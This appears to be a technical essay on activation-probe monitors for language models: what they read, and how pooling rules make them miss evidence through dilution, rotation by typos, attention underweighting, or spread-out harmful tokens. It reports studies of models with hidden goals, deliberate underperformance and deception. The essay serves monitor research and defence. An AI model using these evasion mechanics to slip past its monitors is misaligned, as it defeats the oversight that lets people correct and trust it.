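# Evasion of activation monitors when the evidence lies where they do not read

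## What does an activation monitor read, and what can it miss?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers a large language model computes while producing its output, and flags those that resemble the numbers from earlier examples of misconduct. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes monitors trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the monitors that now run in the public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a monitor built to catch exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells such tools, covers monitors for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring of its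 task instead of doing the task.

Few of these monitors read everything the model computes. Some read the activity at only one word, or at one of eighty stages of the computation. Others read a whole conversation, but a handful of words determine the result. Such monitors can miss evidence of misconduct that lies elsewhere, and how often they do depends on where the evidence usually occurs.

### Tokens, layers and activations

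A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, describe the layers of a transformer as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer adds something to what is already there:

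$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream leaving it. Attention moves information from one token to another, and the feed-forward step transforms the vector at each token. An activation is the vector the model computes at one token and one layer. Most monitors read activations from the residual stream, though some read the attention or feed-forward output before the model adds it to the stream.

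*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that attention at a given token draws on that token and all the tokens before it, while the feed-forward step processes each token separately. The activation at the fiftieth token can therefore contain information from the first fifty tokens but not from any later ones. Similarly, an activation at layer 30 reflects the work of the first 30 layers but not of later layers.

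The last token of a prompt could, in principle, hold a trace of the whole prompt, but that trace may be incomplete. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, note that earlier context reaches a later activation in compressed and filtered form, and that combining many activations recovers information that no single one retains.

A model's activations can be pictured as a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Each cell is a position where a monitor can read. A 1,000-token conversation in an 80-layer model has 80,000 positions. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used a model of that depth, Llama-3.3-70B, and read only layer 31. On such a conversation, its monitors would read 1,000 positions, or 1.25% of the grid, and the variant that used only the last token would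 read one. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used more layers. Its monitors, which are meant to detect statements that a model believes to be false, took activations from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The largest design combines information across tokens and layers, but it still reads only the final user message and the final reply.

### From an activation to a flag

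The part of a monitor that reads activations is a probe. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

The activation is $x$, the weights are $w$ and the constant is $b$. Developers find the weights by training on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, without changing the language model. A second formula usually converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues read several layers at once by joining the layers' activations end to end into one longer vector and applying the same sum.

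The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. The score measures how far an activation extends along that direction, and any component at right angles to it has no effect on the score. Many of the ways a probe can fail come from this insensitivity.

A monitor consists of a probe, a pooling rule and a threshold. A probe that reads many tokens produces many scores or vectors, which the pooling rule combines into a single score, for instance by averaging. If that score passes the threshold, the monitor flags the text.

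Activation probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The language model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers each. Running a separate language model as the monitor, even a small one with four billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their single-layer probes use about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

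A model's internals can also hold evidence that its text lacks. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Training had given the goal to only one of them, so only that model was lying. No reader of the transcripts could tell which one it was, but a probe on the activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. *Loss of oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, calls methods that read internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to compensate if other forms of oversight weaken.

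### Measuring the errors

Suppose a monitor scores nine messages. The five harmless ones score 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6, and the four harmful ones score 3, 5, 8 and 9. With a threshold of 4.5, the monitor flags one of the five harmless messages, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 20%. It misses one of the four harmful messages, so its miss rate is 25%. The true positive rate, the share of harmful messages it flags, is always 100% minus the miss rate, here 75%. Raising the threshold to 7 removes the false positive, but the monitor then flags only half of the harmful messages.

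Moving the threshold can improve one rate while worsening the other, so researchers often choose a threshold that gives a fixed false positive rate, say 1%, and report the true positive rate there. The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless message in which the harmful one scores higher. In the example, the harmful message scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

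A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most of its targets at a low false positive rate. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues preferred had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet at a false positive rate of 1% their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, meaning those where the model's output could lead to significant harm. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. AUROC can also understate a probe's advantage. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested monitors on coding agents with a secret side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But at a false positive rate of 1%, one of their probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. Performance at low false positive rates matters most in practice,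 because even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million harmless requests daily.

Lowering a monitor's threshold reduces misses but also flags more harmless text that resembles harmful text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trace such false alarms to a few tokens with high scores, such as the name of a dangerous substance in a legitimate scientific question.

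A developer can set a monitor to flag more exchanges if a flag leads only to a closer look. In Anthropic's system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier during a month-long trial, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of requests. False alarms from the probe therefore do little harm, but the larger classifier can't catch what the probe misses because it never examines exchanges that the probe lets through.

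### Three ways to ignore part of the grid

A monitor may read only one token, one layer, or one side of the conversation. Kramár and colleagues monitor only prompts, using a single layer from the middle of the model, and leave the model's replies to future work. Cunningham and colleagues instead score the exchange token by token as the reply appears, using activations from every layer. They found that probes using fewer layers did consistently worse.

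A monitor that skips a position can still detect information from it, because attention carries information forward to later tokens. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A detector that read one layer at the final token separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it with an AUROC above 99%. But in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, the last-token probe did poorly on every dataset. They explain that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Reading one token can be enough when the model carries the relevant information to that token, but the probe's design doesn't guarantee that it will.

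A monitor can also read a position and give it almost no weight. Many probes compute a weight for each token from the activations, so the weights, which add up to 1, vary with the text. If one token out of 1,000 gets 0.95 of the weight, the other 999 average about 0.00005 each, and even a very high score at one of them barely changes the total. The probe learns from its training examples which activations should get more weight, so it may give very little to kinds of evidence those examples lacked.

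Averaging can also hide evidence when a message is long. Suppose ten tokens score 8 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A 20-token message then averages 3.5, and the monitor flags it. A 2,000-token message with the same ten tokens averages about −0.96, so the monitor misses it. Kramár and colleagues encountered this problem, called dilution, when harmful content took up a small part of a very long prompt. They had trained their probes on short prompts because training on long ones took more than ten times the resources, and several existing designs did not generalize to long prompts.

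Activation monitors are broadly either selective or dense. A selective monitor reads few positions, or learns to give most of them little weight. A dense monitor lets every token, and ideally every layer, affect the score. Dilution is mostly a problem for dense monitors, so reading more tokens and layers does not by itself make a monitor safer. Its safety also depends on the formula it uses to combine the readings.

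### Three causes of a miss

When a monitor fails to flag a harmful case, the evidence may have been at a position it did not read, at a position it read but in a form it did not detect, or nowhere in the activations. These failures need different fixes, but the monitor's output is the same for all three. The experiments in the following sections help establish which failures occur and when.

The simplest case is evidence at a position the monitor does not read. For example, a monitor that reads only prompts has no access to a reply that turns harmful halfway through. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe at the unread position. If the probe can distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, the position contains usable evidence, and monitoring it should help. For practical purposes, this case also includes evidence that a monitor reads but gives little weight or averages away,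 although the fix there is to change the pooling rule rather than read more positions.

When the evidence takes a different form, the problem is harder to spot because the monitor is still reading the right place. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) studied ordinary typos. A single typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average without changing its length. A linear probe measures along one direction, so a rotation that large can remove much of the score. Adding about three typos near the end of each message, where the probe read a single token, left the message's intent unchanged and lowered AUROC by just 0.55 percentage points. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious messages that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The miss rate rose more than fivefold, and moving the threshold could not restore the original performance.

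A turn is not always so damaging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* examined probes trained on one model and applied to models derived from it by further training. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by up to 35°, but the probes' AUROC stayed about the same. This is plausible because about 82% of the separation still lies along the old direction after a 35° turn, which may be enough if the two groups were far apart to begin with.

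The evidence may also be absent, in which case reading different positions won't help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With customers on the free tier, the model behaved as it had before the training. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%. At the same false positive rate, it flagged only 2% of the denials on the free tier, no better than chance. They suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona in some sense does not believe it has a hidden goal. If so, a probe that detects statements the model believes to be false would have nothing to detect in those denials.

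That reading may well be right, but it is difficult to show that the activations contain no difference. The AUROC on the free tier was 75%, well above the 50% expected by chance, so some difference remained. Barez and colleagues warn more generally against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a model does not encode something, since a different probe, or the same one at another position, might succeed. A probe's performance can also depend on context. Another model in the same study had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose and to deny it, and the probe could hardly distinguish its false denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 63%. The AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the model's deliberate failure.

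## How does the pooling rule decide which tokens count?

Two monitors can use the same probe on the same tokens and still classify a text differently because they pool the token scores differently. One pooling rule can flag the text because of a short harmful passage, while the other averages that passage's scores with the rest, so they have little effect on the result.

In the formulas below, a text has $n$ tokens, $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, and $s_j = w \cdot x_j + b$ is the probe's score there. The monitor flags the text if the pooled score $S$ passes the threshold.

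### Reading the last token or averaging all of them

The last-token rule uses the score at the end of the text and ignores the rest:

$$S_{\text{last}} = s_n$$

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, $1/n$:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

With a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average.

Which pooling rule works better depends on where the evidence is. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared pooling rules on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They tested probes on high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, in which the evidence is spread across the text. The three probes that used every token had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.77, while the two last-token probes had 0.69.

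The ranking reversed for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The replies in that dataset followed a template, and a sycophantic reply usually differed from a candid one only in its final word. The last-token probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.88 on new material, while the mean probes came last because they averaged that one informative word with about a dozen uninformative ones. Formatting tokens can also dilute the signal. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens were markers that were identical in both classes, and Bajwa and Poesio removed them for this reason.

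A mean also depends on which tokens it covers. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested several pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens. Using only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, while a mean over all tokens gave 0.853. A mean over the reply alone gave 0.932, so including the prompt accounted for about four-fifths of the drop.

Developers can also put the evidence at the end of the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and fill in the model's answer themselves. Their simplest probes read the last token of that answer, where the model's attention may have gathered information about the earlier reply. The researchers score the conversation once with "Yes." as the answer and once with "No.", then subtract one score from the other to cancel anything in the context that raises both equally.

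Neither mean pooling nor last-token pooling is better in general. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that mean probes generally performed better than last-token probes on one collection of classification tasks and worse on another.

### Giving high scores more weight

Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which tokens with higher scores get larger weights:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j s_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

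Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of token $j$, $\exp$ is the exponential function, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more weight high-scoring tokens get. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores 6 points more than another gets about 403 times its weight. At 5, the temperature that McKenzie and colleagues used, it gets only 3.3 times the weight. The effect of a given temperature depends on the size of the scores, which varies from probe to probe.

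A very high temperature makes the weights almost equal, which turns softmax pooling into a mean. As the temperature approaches zero, the highest-scoring token takes all the weight, and the rule becomes the maximum:

$$S_{\text{max}} = \max_{j} s_j$$

The maximum suits evidence that appears in a few words. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, it was generally weaker than the mean but nearly matched the best probes on a set of doctor–patient dialogues, where they suggest that specific words reveal the stakes. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance content, got its best results from a maximum on the social and governance tasks and from the last token on the environmental one. It takes the maximum separately for each number in the activation, so the pooled vector can combine values from many tokens. It also notes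 that a maximum is more sensitive to outliers than a mean.

Kramár and colleagues extended the idea in a design called MultiMax:

$$S_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

The vector $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small neural network transforms it. The probe has $H$ heads, each with its own direction $v_h$. Each head takes the score of the token that scores highest along its direction, and the rule adds up these scores. With ten heads, at most ten tokens determine the probe's score, however long the text is.

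### The two parts of an attention probe

A softmax probe uses the same score to decide how much a token counts and what it contributes. An attention probe uses two separate learned vectors:

$$S_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(q \cdot x_k)}$$

An attention probe uses a query vector $q$ to set each token's weight and a value vector $v$ to score the token's content. In a softmax probe, a token that looks more harmful always gets a larger weight, but in an attention probe it may not.

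Suppose ten tokens have a query score of 10 and a value of −1, and an eleventh has a query score of 0 and a value of +50. The eleventh token contains the strongest evidence of harm, but its weight is only about 0.0000045, and the pooled score is −0.9998. Its value would have to exceed 220,000 to raise the pooled score to zero.

In one case reported by McKenzie and colleagues, the value part of their probe gave the word "jammer" a high score, but the query part gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. In a prompt about money laundering, "money" and "launder" scored high on both parts, and the probe correctly classified that prompt as high-stakes.

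Research on sound recognition suggests how the two parts come to disagree. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, studied networks that learn to find sounds in recordings when the training labels say only whether a sound occurs somewhere in the clip. Monitor developers often have the same kind of label, one per conversation. If $u_j$ is a token's weight before normalisation and $s_j$ its value, the effect of the weight on the pooled score is

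$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial u_j} = \frac{s_j - S}{\sum_k u_k}$$

The expression is positive for tokens with values above the pooled score and negative for those below it. On a harmful example, training pushes $S$ up, so it shifts weight towards the tokens with high values. On a harmless example, training pushes $S$ down, and it can do so by shifting weight away from those tokens while leaving their values high. One of Wang and colleagues' recordings had bicycle noise but no bus. The network gave a high probability of a bus between the fourth and sixth seconds, but it still gave the right answer for the whole clip because it had put most of the weight at around eight seconds, where the probability was low.

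The "jammer" case has the same pattern, although McKenzie and colleagues did not trace it to training. If a monitor's training data contain many harmless texts with alarming words, giving those words less weight prevents false alarms. The same weighting could hide an alarming word in a harmful text with similar wording.

When the evidence has a consistent location, the query part can learn to find it. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy examples, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the word that gave the answer. On this task, it performed about as well as the last-token probes, while the mean probes did worse.

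Attention probes include several simpler pooling rules as special cases. If $q$ is zero, all tokens get equal weight and the probe takes a mean. If $q$ and $v$ point in the same direction, the probe does softmax pooling. EleutherAI's version adds a learned term that favours earlier or later tokens, and if it favours later tokens strongly enough, the last token gets all the weight. But training does not always find the best of these rules. On the tasks where last-token probes beat mean probes, EleutherAI's eight-head attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. Giving a probe more heads, each with its own query and value vectors, also tended to spread the weight over more tokens.

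### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

Other rules average over a short stretch of text instead of the whole. The maximum of rolling means slides a window along the text, averages the scores inside it at each step, and keeps the highest average:

$$S_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{i}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$$

$T$ is the window's width in tokens, and $i$ is its first token. McKenzie and colleagues used a width of 40, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a study of unsafe responses, used 16. The rule suits an unbroken passage at least as long as the window. A much shorter passage gets a weaker score because the window also includes the harmless words around it.

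Kramár and colleagues combined the windows with attention, using a default width of 10. Their rule averages the token values in each window, weighted by attention and normalized by the total weight in that window, so tokens elsewhere in the text cannot weaken the result. But if one token has almost all the weight in its window, the average is close to that token's value, so this version protects less against a single misleading token than a plain rolling mean does.

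A monitor that reads a reply as the model writes it cannot wait for the end before pooling. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on the average of the most recent $M$ scores, with $M = 16$:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}$$

Smoothing keeps one token with an unusually high score from flagging the whole exchange. Some replies begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. Because the label covers the whole exchange, ordinary training would push the probe to score the harmless opening as partly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by using softmax weights in the training loss, so that the probe's errors count most at positions where its score is high. They use the softmax only in training, not to pool the scores later.

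Once the monitor is running, they replace the window with an exponential moving average:

$$\hat{s}_t = \gamma s_t + (1-\gamma)\hat{s}_{t-1}$$

The smoothing constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest score. A score from $k$ tokens earlier has weight $\gamma(1-\gamma)^k$, so its influence shrinks gradually. The system stores only one number between tokens, whereas a window would require the last 16 scores. A high average at any point in the reply triggers a flag, so the pooled score for the whole reply is effectively the maximum of $\hat{s}_t$. When Kramár et al. tested this kind of smoothing, they set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which gives the newest token half the weight. He et al. used 0.1, which gives the last ten inputs to the average about 65% of the weight.

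To avoid false alarms from a few high-scoring tokens, He and colleagues train their probe on the average of the $K$ highest-scoring windows:

$$S_{\text{top-}K} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar{s}_t$$

The set $\mathcal{T}_K$ contains the $K$ windows with the highest averages, where $K$ is 8 and each window is 16 tokens wide. The rule is meant to require several windows to support a harmful verdict, which suits evidence that continues over a stretch of text. However, the windows start one token apart and overlap heavily, so all eight can come from the same place. A single high-scoring token falls inside 16 windows, so averaging within each window protects against an isolated token, but averaging the top eight adds no further protection.

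He and colleagues also penalize widely varying window scores during training, which discourages isolated peaks. They apply this penalty only to harmless examples, because the evidence in a harmful exchange may lie in several separate places. For live monitoring, they apply exponential smoothing to the window averages.

### How length hides a short passage

An example shows how these rules differ. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a document contains ten adjacent harmful tokens that score +5 each, while every other token scores −1. The table gives the pooled score when the document has 1,000 tokens and 100,000 tokens. The last column is for a harmless document of 1,000 tokens in which one token happens to score +5.

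| Pooling rule | 1,000 tokens, ten harmful | 100,000 tokens, ten harmful | 1,000 harmless tokens, one stray +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 3.82 | −0.77 | 0.73 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means, width 10 | 5 | 5 | −0.40 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\gamma = 0.1$, starting at −1 | 2.91 | 2.91 | −0.40 |
| Top 8 windows of width 16 | 2.70 | 2.70 | −0.63 |

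The mean misses the passage at both lengths, which is the simplest form of dilution. The ten harmful tokens add 50 points to the total, and 50 harmless tokens cancel those points, so the mean fails on any document longer than 60 tokens.

Softmax pooling catches the passage in the shorter document but misses it in the longer one. The ten harmful tokens share 80% of the weight at 1,000 tokens but only 4% at 100,000. Each harmful token still has about 403 times the weight of a harmless one, but harmless tokens now outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one. The score falls below zero at about 20,000 tokens.

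The temperature makes a large difference. If $m$ harmful tokens score $a$ each and the rest score $-c$, softmax pooling misses them once the number of harmless tokens exceeds

$$m\,\frac{a}{c}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a+c}{\tau}\right)$$

The limit grows exponentially with the gap between the harmful and harmless scores but shrinks rapidly as the temperature rises. At the temperature of 5 used by McKenzie and colleagues, the same passage would fall below the threshold in any document longer than about 176 tokens, and the 1,000-token document would score −0.81.

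An attention probe's result depends on its query vector. If the harmful tokens' query scores are 6 points higher than the other tokens' scores, the weights and the result are the same as for softmax at temperature 1. If the scores are equal, the result is the same as for the mean. If the harmful tokens' scores are 6 points lower, the pooled score is almost exactly −1 at either length.

No choice of query vector removes the problem entirely. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that softmax weights must spread out as the number of items grows. If the scores that set the weights differ by at most $\delta$, every weight lies within these limits:

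$$\frac{1}{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\tau}\right) \le \alpha_j \le \frac{1}{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\tau}\right)$$

The numerator of a weight is at most the exponential of the highest possible score, and the denominator is at least $n$ times the exponential of the lowest. Dividing the first bound by the second gives the upper limit on the weight, and swapping the highest and lowest scores gives the lower limit. In the example, $\delta$ is 6, so no token can have more than 40% of the weight at 1,000 tokens or more than 0.4% at 100,000. A probe can delay this dilution by learning larger differences between scores, but for any fixed difference, a long enough text will still make every token's weight small.

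Veličković and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network they trained to find the largest of up to 16 items. At those sizes, the network put nearly all its attention on the largest item. As the researchers repeatedly doubled the number of items, its attention weights became more equal.

Their result also matters for last-token probes, because the attention inside language models uses softmax weights too. In the example, the last-token rule would give −1 unless the passage came at the end. In a real model, attention may carry information about the passage forward to the last token. But Veličković and colleagues proved that with enough tokens, every attention head that covers the whole text must spread its weight thinly. When they gave the model Gemma 2B a file of about 4,000 tokens, the scores within a head differed by 5.7 on average, close to the 6 in the example. Dilution could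 therefore weaken the evidence before a last-token probe reads it. The theorem does not show how long a text must be before this matters in practice, since a large model has many heads and layers that could preserve the information.

### How a single token causes a false alarm

Pooling rules that resist dilution can also flag harmless documents, as the last column of the table shows. The maximum gives the harmless document the same score, 5, as the harmful ones. No threshold can separate them, because the maximum is 5 whether one token scores +5 or ten do. Softmax pooling also flags the harmless document, though with a much lower score.

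False alarms from a maximum become more common as texts get longer. Adding a token can raise the highest score but never lower it. If each harmless token has a probability $p$ of passing the threshold, independently of the others, the probability of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at one in 100,000, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. At 100,000 tokens the chance is 63%. Real tokens are not independent, since a text about chemistry will contain many words that score highly, but the chance still rises with length. As a text grows, a mean becomes less sensitive to a short passage, and a maximum becomes more likely to cause a false alarm. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on very long prompts, the mean probe missed nearly all the attacks, while one MultiMax probe caught them all but flagged most of the harmless prompts.

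Attention probes can also overreact to one word. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. When they removed the word "emergency", the probe classified it as low-stakes.

The windowed rules in the table catch the passage at both lengths and ignore the stray token, but they rely on harmful tokens occurring together. If the ten harmful tokens were 100 tokens apart, no window of width 10 could contain more than one of them, and the rolling mean would be −0.40, the same as for the harmless document. The maximum would still be 5 and the softmax score still 3.82, because neither depends on token order. Cunningham and colleagues expect harmful content to produce consistent evidence over consecutive tokens, which is plausible for a set of instructions written out in full but less certain for a conversation in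 which each message adds a little.

The width of the window matters too. With a width of 40, the ten-token passage averages 0.5 and the monitor still flags it. With a width of 100, it averages −0.40 and the monitor misses it. A narrower window raises the risk of false alarms, since at a width of 1 the rule is the same as taking the maximum. Exponential smoothing has the same tradeoff. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the stray token would lift the average from −1 to 2 and cause a false alarm.

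### Changing the rule after training

The table compares the rules on fixed token scores, but the rule used in training also affects what the probe learns. A mean sends the same training signal to every token, while a maximum sends it only to the highest-scoring one, so a probe trained with a maximum may learn from just one of several pieces of evidence in a text. In Wang and colleagues' tests on vehicle and warning sounds, the network trained with a maximum found 28% of the one-second segments that contained a target sound, compared with 49% for the network trained with a mean. The second network also produced many more false alarms, because averaging had trained it to raise its scores throughout any recording that contained the sound.

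A probe trained under one rule may therefore do badly under another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum over all tokens was worse than reading the last token in every case it tested. But the probe's direction came from last-token activations, and the researchers did not fit a new one on all tokens, so the result shows only that this direction does not transfer to other tokens. A probe trained to use the maximum might still do well.

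Sharpening a softmax after training has a similar problem. Veličković and colleagues considered setting the temperature of a trained network to zero, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring item. They warn that this lowers accuracy when the wrong item scores highest, an error that a softer average would partly correct. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless train some probes with attention and switch to a maximum when the monitor runs, so the quality of those monitors depends partly on how well the learned scores work with a maximum.

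Pooling can also matter less than other choices. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three models. The best rule, a hierarchical form of windowed averaging, had a mean AUROC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. On moderately difficult concepts, the gap was between 0.04 and 0.11. Changing the method for finding the probe's direction made a difference of 0.15. However, nearly all the passages were between 300 and 500 tokens long, so the benchmark does not test what happens when a text becomes a hundred times longer, which is where the rules in the worked example differ most.

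### Dense and selective are matters of degree

Pooling rules do not divide monitors cleanly into dense and selective, because a monitor can read every token and still base its score on only a few. Mean pooling weights every token equally, yet it can miss a short passage. Max pooling also reads every token, so no token can escape it by position alone, but a single token determines the score.

The same probe can even move from one class to the other as the text gets longer. One way to measure how widely a rule spreads its weight is the effective number of tokens:

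$$n_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j\right)$$

The negated sum is the entropy of the weights, which EleutherAI used to compare attention probes. If all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$, and if one token has all the weight, it equals 1. The softmax probe in the worked example detects the harmful passage in the document of 1,000 tokens, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 41, or 4% of the text. It misses the passage in the document of 100,000 tokens, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 82,000, or 82% of the text, and the probe is nearly dense rather than selective.

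## Where in the tokens and layers does the evidence sit?

A monitor that skips most tokens misses little if the tokens it reads contain the same evidence as the ones it skips. It fails if the evidence lies in a single sentence that it skips and leaves no trace elsewhere.

Researchers can learn what a probe can decode from the activations by comparing probes at different positions, or by retraining a probe without one of the positions it used to read. To learn whether the model uses that information, they have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

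### Evidence repeated at many tokens

A model told not to mention something still has to process the instruction. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate texts about a concept, such as white bears, from similar texts without it. The AUROC, averaged over layers, was 0.860 for probes that read only the last token, 0.880 for those that read the tokens associated with the concept, and 0.919 for those that averaged all tokens.

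They then ran the probes on prompts that forbade the concept, keeping only cases where the model obeyed. With mean pooling, these prompts scored far higher than prompts that left the concept out, and the gap persisted across nearly all layers. At the last token, the gap was smaller, peaked at layer 3 and faded in deeper layers.

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the information is spread broadly over the tokens, but the mean-pooling result does not establish this. The forbidden words are in the prompt, so an average that includes them could reveal the concept even if no other token carried information about it. The last-token result is better evidence that the information is repeated at other tokens, since attention must have moved it there. But in their example the forbidden words come at the end of the prompt, so attention had to move the information only a short distance.

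The experiment also shows that evidence repeated across many tokens may indicate only that a concept is mentioned, not that it is requested. At layer 1, the mean-pooled probes scored prompts that forbade the concept at 0.79 on average, slightly higher than the 0.76 for prompts that asked for it. A monitor that detects a topic this way would flag an instruction to avoid weapons as well as a request for them.

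Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, removed tokens from their probes' input to test whether the evidence is repeated across tokens. They altered one step in a model's written reasoning, for instance by changing a number in a sum, then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The model ignored the error, corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. Their probes on Gemma-2-9B predicted the outcome from activations at three tokens, one before the altered step, one at it and one after it. Removing any one of these tokens and retraining the probes lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, and in most cases by less than one.

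This is weaker support for selective monitors than it seems. The three tokens are close together, and the later ones can draw on the earlier ones through attention, so some overlap is expected. The best probe for the three-way prediction was right 75.3% of the time, only 8.1 points better than always guessing the most common outcome, so there was little accuracy to lose. The labels also describe how a model handles an error, and error handling may leave different traces from deception.

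### Evidence concentrated in one sentence

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the moment when a reasoning model commits to deceiving someone. They placed four models in five settings, including a bluffing card game and a used-car sale, where deception paid but no instruction asked for it. They cut the model's reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model complete it 50 times, and counted the deceptive completions. If $p_k$ is the share of deceptive completions after $k$ sentences, the effect of sentence $k$ is

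$$\Delta_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$$

They call a sentence a commitment to deception if it raises the share by more than 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of the deceptive traces contained such a sentence, and the first one came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. They found no comparable jump in the other deceptive traces, perhaps because the probability of deception rose gradually or was high from the start.

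The traces had a mean length of between 43 and 70 sentences, so a monitor that averaged activations over the whole trace would give a single decisive sentence of typical length only about 1.4% to 2.3% of the weight. A monitor that read only the prompt, or only the first half of the reasoning, would usually stop reading before the commitment.

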